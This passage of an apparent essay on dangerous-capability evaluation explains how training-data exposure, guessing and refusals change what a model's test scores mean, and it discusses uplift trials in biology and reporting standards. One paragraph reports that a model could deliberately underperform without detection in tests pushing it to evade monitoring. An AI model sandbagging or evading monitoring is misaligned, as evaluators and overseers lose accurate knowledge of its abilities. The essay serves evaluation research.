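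pass: [1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)] / r

failure: (1 − a)(1 − r) / (1 − r) = 1 − a

Suppose a model with the skill has a 0.8 chance of solving an item by using it (a = 0.8), and r is the chance of passing by recall. For a well-exposed item with r = 0.6, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 0.92 / 0.6, or about 1.5. An evaluator who starts with even odds should then be 61 percent confident in the skill. For an item the model has hardly seen, with r = 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.81 / 0.05, or about 16, and the same evaluator should be 94 percent confident. A failure on either item multiplies the odds by 0.2, which leaves the evaluator 17 percent confident. Exposure doesn't change this factor because a failure means that recall failed, whether or not the model has the skill.

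The same arithmetic applies to whole tests. With r = 0.6, we would expect a score of about 92 percent from a model with the skill and 60 percent from one without it. Passing seven of ten such items is closer to the second, and it lowers the odds of general skill to about a sixth of what they were (1.53⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.16). With r = 0.05, the expected scores are 81 and 5 percent, so seven passes out of ten would be overwhelming evidence of the skill. The same score of 70 percent can therefore support opposite conclusions about two models. Multiplying the factors assumes that the items are independent, which they aren't if one textbook answers several of them, so the evidence from a whole test is usually weaker than the product suggests.

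An evaluator rarely knows r. The trivia experiments give a rough idea of how recall rises with the count, but the curve differs between models, so it is better to try several values of r. At r = 0.3 a pass multiplies the odds by 2.9, and at r = 0.9 it multiplies them by only 1.1.

### Guessing, practice and refusals

On a multiple-choice test, a model can also pass by guessing. If it guesses among four options whenever skill and recall fail, a model without the skill passes with probability r + (1 − r)/4. For r = 0.05 this is about 0.29, and the factor for a pass falls from 16 to 3. A correct answer on a multiple-choice test like WMDP is therefore fairly weak evidence of general skill, even when the model has hardly seen the material.

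The calculation also assumes that exposure affects only recall, but exposure can build the skill too, as it did in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment with school mathematics problems. Exposure to worked examples should therefore raise an evaluator's starting odds that the model has the skill. Suppose those odds are 2 to 1 for a model that has seen thousands of worked examples and 1 to 4 for one that has seen hardly any. A pass with r = 0.6 raises the first model's odds to about 3 to 1, and a pass with r = 0.05 raises the second's to about 4 to 1. The final odds are similar, even though the second pass raised the odds by a factor ten times as large. Copies of the answer raise r, while examples of the procedure may raise the odds of real skill, which is a reason to count the two separately.

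Failures can mislead too, because a model that knows the answer may refuse to give it. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent when OpenAI tested it on 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. To get an upper bound, OpenAI also counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. This raised the score to 90 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so Astra withheld a full answer on 16. Excluding those 16 would give 38 of 44, or 86 percent.

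If a model refuses 30 percent of items whether or not it has the skill, and the evaluator scores refusals as failures, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.61 when r = 0.6 and by 0.45 when r = 0.05. The factor for a pass doesn't change. The table lists these results for a = 0.8.

| Result | Well-exposed item (r = 0.6) | Little-exposed item (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, open-ended question | 1.5 | 16 |
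| Pass, four options | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Failure, no refusals | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Failure, open-ended, 30% refusals counted as failures | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Some refusals are hard to spot. In tests for the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta found that one model sometimes answered hacking challenges with general advice instead of attempting the steps. Meta also found that its own model did better on written biology and chemistry questions without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. Anthropic avoids many refusals by running its tests for known biological weapons on a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the safety training removed, though even that version occasionally refused.

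A model might also fail on purpose. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, includes evidence that developers can make a model underperform on chosen tests. OpenAI reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. An evaluator should therefore check for refusals, try several prompts and look for signs of deliberate underperformance before treating a failure as evidence that a model lacks a skill.

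### The four combinations

When a model passes a well-exposed item, it can supply the knowledge, but it may or may not be able to solve new problems. The natural next step is to test it on less exposed items. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, it then built an internal version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the company's previous model, so contamination of the public test does not fully explain its ability.

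During that second test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is close to the ideal case of a pass with low exposure, because Astra couldn't have recalled a published account of them. Of the four combinations, a pass with low exposure should worry an evaluator most, because a skill that works on unfamiliar problems probably extends beyond the test. The evaluator should first check that exposure was low, since a search may have missed semantic duplicates or data from the final stages of training. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator should also check whether the model may have guessed.

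A failure on a well-exposed item is surprising, so the first thing to check is whether refusals or poor prompts caused it. If they didn't, the model has probably not retained the material in a usable form. OpenAI's modified version of ProtocolQA may be an example. The model is given a commonly published laboratory procedure with serious errors added, along with a description of the failed result, and has to say how to fix it. Astra scored 41 percent, or 45 percent with refusals counted as successes, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54 percent. These procedures are presumably common in Astra's training data, though OpenAI gives no counts.

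On a similar test built from unpublished procedures, Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after the same adjustment, compared with 36 percent for an expert at the 80th percentile. If recall of published procedures explained its scores, we would expect the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and the two expert groups had only 19 and 12 members, but it gives evaluators a reason not to assume that the more exposed test is always easier.

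A failure on an item with little exposure in pretraining data suggests that the model neither knows the answer nor can work it out. This is limited reassurance if a document or search tool could supply the missing fact, as abstracts did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. A better test gives the model the background it needs. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to predict how single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, affect its function. OpenAI gave it about half of a set of unpublished measurements of 411 variants and asked it to predict the rest, which excluded well-studied variants. Astra's predictions reached an R² of 0.40, where 1 would be perfect, below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.60. Because Astra had about half the data, a simple gap in its memory is a less likely explanation for the shortfall.

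### Adjusting a score for frequency

Evaluators may want a single score that allows for exposure, especially when they compare models. One way is to fit a line relating a model's accuracy on each item to the logarithm of the item's count. The slope then gives an estimate of what the model would have scored at some reference level of exposure:

adjusted score = S − b(m − m₀)

Here S is the actual score, m is the average log₁₀ count of the items, m₀ is the reference value, and b is the number of points the model gains for each tenfold increase in the count.

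Suppose model A scores 75 percent on a test whose answers typically appear 1,000 times in its training data, so m = 3. Model B scores 65 percent on the same test, but the answers typically appear only 10 times in its data, so m = 1. If b is 10 and the reference level is 10 copies, A's adjusted score is 75 − 10 × (3 − 1) = 55. B's score stays at 65, so B leads by 10 points after the adjustment.

Errors in the counts spoil this correction in a predictable direction. Random errors put some rare items among the common ones and some common items among the rare, which blurs the difference in accuracy between them and makes the fitted line too flat. Statisticians call this regression dilution. On average, the fitted slope is

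b × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log counts and E is the variance of the errors. If a third of the counts are wrong by more than a factor of ten, E is about 1 in log₁₀ units. If V is also 1, the fitted slope is 5 instead of 10. Model A's adjusted score is then 75 − 5 × 2 = 65, and the two models appear equal. The noisy counts have removed only half of A's advantage from exposure.

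An evaluator can estimate the size of the errors by having people carefully recount a sample of items, and then correct the fitted slope by dividing it by V / (V + E), where V is the variance in true exposure and E is the variance of the errors. This works only if the errors are random. A search that misses most paraphrases of long questions, for instance, makes long questions look rare, and no single correction factor will fix that.

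The adjustment can also remove too much. Part of the slope reflects difficulty if common facts are easier to learn, and part reflects real skill if the common material taught the model a method. A formula based on log counts also can't directly estimate performance at zero exposure, because zero has no logarithm. An adjusted score is therefore best shown beside the scores for different levels of exposure. It is relevant only to whether the model can solve new problems, because a statistical correction doesn't change what dangerous knowledge the model can already supply.

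### From knowledge to practical help

A model can have extensive hazardous knowledge and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. The best test of this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading language models (77 people) or the internet with AI tools blocked (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless substitute, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block risky requests.

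Only four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The largest difference on any task was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a gap just short of statistical significance. In an analysis planned after the results were known, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest hindrance or a substantial benefit.

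These results contrast sharply with the models' test scores. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors notes that o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Forecasters had also expected the models to help more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. Hong and colleagues report that respondents predicted 27 percent of participants would complete the core tasks with models and 12 percent without.

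The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40 percent never uploaded an image, though those who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. METR adds in its commentary that the trial covered only novices, and that people outside a study might have months to learn how to use a model or build tools around it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

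Hong and colleagues didn't measure exposure, so we can't tell from their trial whether the models added little because their knowledge was already public. Some of the obstacles were unrelated to exposure. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique that text only describes. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a routine procedure, but struggled with assembling DNA, which required the models to analyse particular sequences. The models often got these wrong. This suggests that the models are better at repeating common procedures than at solving specific problems, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

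Models help much more when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology problems as novices with only the internet. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites another study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

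In the study of eight problem sets, the comparison group could search everything on the public web and still did far worse. Public material can be hard to find, understand or combine, so a high count doesn't show that a search engine would have been enough. But a few participants found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, which would let a person without a model look up the answer. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests.

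Having experts compare a model with public sources is cheaper than running a trial. Anthropic's reviewers rate a model's help on a scale from 0 ("no useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search") to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology reviewers gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Of the three chemistry experts whose scores Anthropic describes, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Reviewers disagree too widely for a few of them to replace a comparison group.

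A future trial could test the role of exposure by choosing tasks at several exposure levels and comparing people with and without a model at each level. If the model's advantage shrank as exposure rose, an exposure estimate would help predict how much a model adds beyond a search engine. The advantage might instead grow, because models also recall common material more reliably.

### Should exposed results count for less?

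Discounting exposed results can help avoid two errors. First, a developer that mistakes recall for general skill may impose restrictions that block legitimate research. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes stop harmless work. Second, exposure can distort comparisons between models. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common assessment in which a developer checks whether a new model outperforms one already considered safe. If the new model has seen more of the test material, it will look more capable than it is.

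Correcting for exposure can also be a reason for more caution. Meta judged its Code World Model partly by comparing it with open models that anyone could already download. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it scored 63.6 percent, while the others scored between 61.4 and 70.5 percent. If the others owed more of their scores to recall, Meta's model could have been better than them at new problems despite its middling score.

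Someone seeking dangerous information gets the same answer however the model learned it, so exposure shouldn't affect the judgement of whether a model can supply known material. It also isn't safe to dismiss a result because the material is public, since novices did much better with models than with search engines. Musheno proposes asking what a model adds to the tools a particular person already has. An exposure count can help frame that question, but only a comparison between people with and without the model can answer it.

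A more troubling objection is that the developer usually controls the training data, the counting and the decision to release the model. A company that wanted to release a model could attribute every worrying pass to recall, and outsiders couldn't check. It would help if the developer committed to a rule before the test, for example that exposure alone will never lower a risk rating and that a high score on exposed items will trigger a new test with less exposed ones. If the model passes the new test, discounting the first score for exposure would have been a mistake. If it fails after a proper check for refusals and weak prompting, the developer no longer needs the discount because it has direct evidence of how the model handles new problems.

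Following this rule takes time and money, and fresh tests of dangerous skills are hard to write. But running an unnecessary test does much less harm than releasing a model whose abilities the developer has wrongly dismissed. Where no fresh test exists, the developer should treat the model's ability to solve new problems as unknown and set safeguards on that basis.

### What a report should state

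A reader can interpret an exposure estimate only if the report explains how the evaluator made it. This is what a report on an invented test of boiling points might include:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Passages that supply the answer in any wording, with worked examples of the method counted separately |
| Corpus | All text from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, weighted by the number of passes |
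| Method | Exact-text and embedding searches, with a language model judge and human checks of items with few matches |
| Error | The search found 85% of 400 known matches, and 3% of the matches it reported were wrong |

If the evaluator searched a proxy corpus, the report should say so and give a range of estimates. It should also count refusals separately. Most usefully, it should break the score down by exposure:

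| Passages found | Items | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 27 | 45% | 33–58% |
| 1 to 10 | 120 | 72 | 60% | 51–68% |
| 11 to 100 | 140 | 105 | 75% | 67–81% |
| More than 100 | 80 | 68 | 85% | 76–91% |

The overall score of 68 percent is the right figure for judging how much of this knowledge the model can supply. The first row is more relevant to new problems. Its score of 45 percent is well above chance for questions with four options, but correcting for random guessing suggests that the model knew or worked out only about 27 percent of the answers. The interval is wide because the row contains only 60 items, so an evaluator who cares about new problems should include more items with little exposure from the start.

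Current reports fall well short of this. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found adequate information about overlap with public tests for only nine. Four of those had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods for measuring overlap and their results. The standard was lenient, since it didn't consider how good those methods were.

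To protect dangerous capability tests from contamination, developers mostly rely on keeping the questions private. OpenAI calls its 60 laboratory questions "uncontaminated" because it created them with a partner and never published them. For its test of unpublished procedures, any expert who adapted a published procedure had to change at least several steps. These precautions are sensible, but neither OpenAI's descriptions of these tests nor Anthropic's descriptions of its automated tests for known biological weapons include counts of the underlying facts or methods in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues also warn that test questions sent to a model may end up in stored data that a developer later uses for training.

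Developers could report exposure estimates in the kinds of documents they already publish. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on decontamination in its chapter on general capabilities, and a similar section could accompany the dangerous capability results. Developers could also add exposure estimates to the 28-criterion checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations.

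### The risk of publishing counts

A detailed exposure estimate for hazardous knowledge could itself be dangerous, even if the evaluator keeps the matching passages secret. A reader who sees a high count for a particular question can infer that a search is likely to succeed. If the count is low and the model answered correctly, the reader has reason to think the model knows something few sources contain.

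Publishing totals for groups of questions reduces this risk if the groups are large and stay the same between reports. If a developer reports 412 matching passages for 20 questions, and later 409 after dropping one, anyone who knows which question the developer dropped can work out that it had three matches. The table of scores by exposure avoids most of these problems because it doesn't identify any question or source. A developer could also merge rows that contain very few items and leave out breakdowns by narrow topic.

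Evaluators can limit what they collect. They need only a labelled random sample to estimate how common a kind of text is, and nobody needs to keep a complete list of matching documents once the labels are final. Developers have a good reason to compile a list if they intend to remove the documents from future training data. They should then protect it as carefully as the test questions, along with the search logs, which may contain the same information.

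Secrecy means outsiders have to trust the developer's figures. A government institute or another vetted auditor could repeat the count on the developer's machines and publish only whether the results agree. The developer could also run the same software on a harmless test, such as one about boiling points, and release all the questions, matching passages, judge's decisions and code. Other researchers could then find faults in the method without seeing any hazardous text, though error rates measured on harmless material may not hold for the real test.
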